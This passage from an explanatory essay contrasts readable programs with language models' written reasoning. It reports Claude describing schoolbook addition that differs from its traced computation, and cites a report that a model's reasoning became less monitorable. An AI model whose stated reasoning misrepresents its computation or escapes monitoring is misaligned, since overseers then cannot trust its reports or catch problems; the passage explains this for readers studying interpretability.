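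Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is less transparent than a program, because a program determines the action. When Kohler and colleagues replaced "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y" in the Pong program, the paddle began to follow the rule they had written. A language model's written reasoning can influence its answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues, but the network computes the answer and doesn't have to follow the text.

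The addition example shows how much a model's explanation can differ from its computation. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1, but the pathways they had traced worked differently. Claude gave this explanation after the fact, and reasoning that a model writes while it solves a hard problem may be more informative. Even so, OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) that its model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that reading it was a less reliable way to catch problems than before.

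A program loses this advantage if it relies on a neural network for the important judgement. For example, anyone can read the line "if looks_dangerous(image): brake", which determines when the car brakes. But if looks_dangerous is a neural network, a reader learns almost nothing from the line about which situations will make the car stop.
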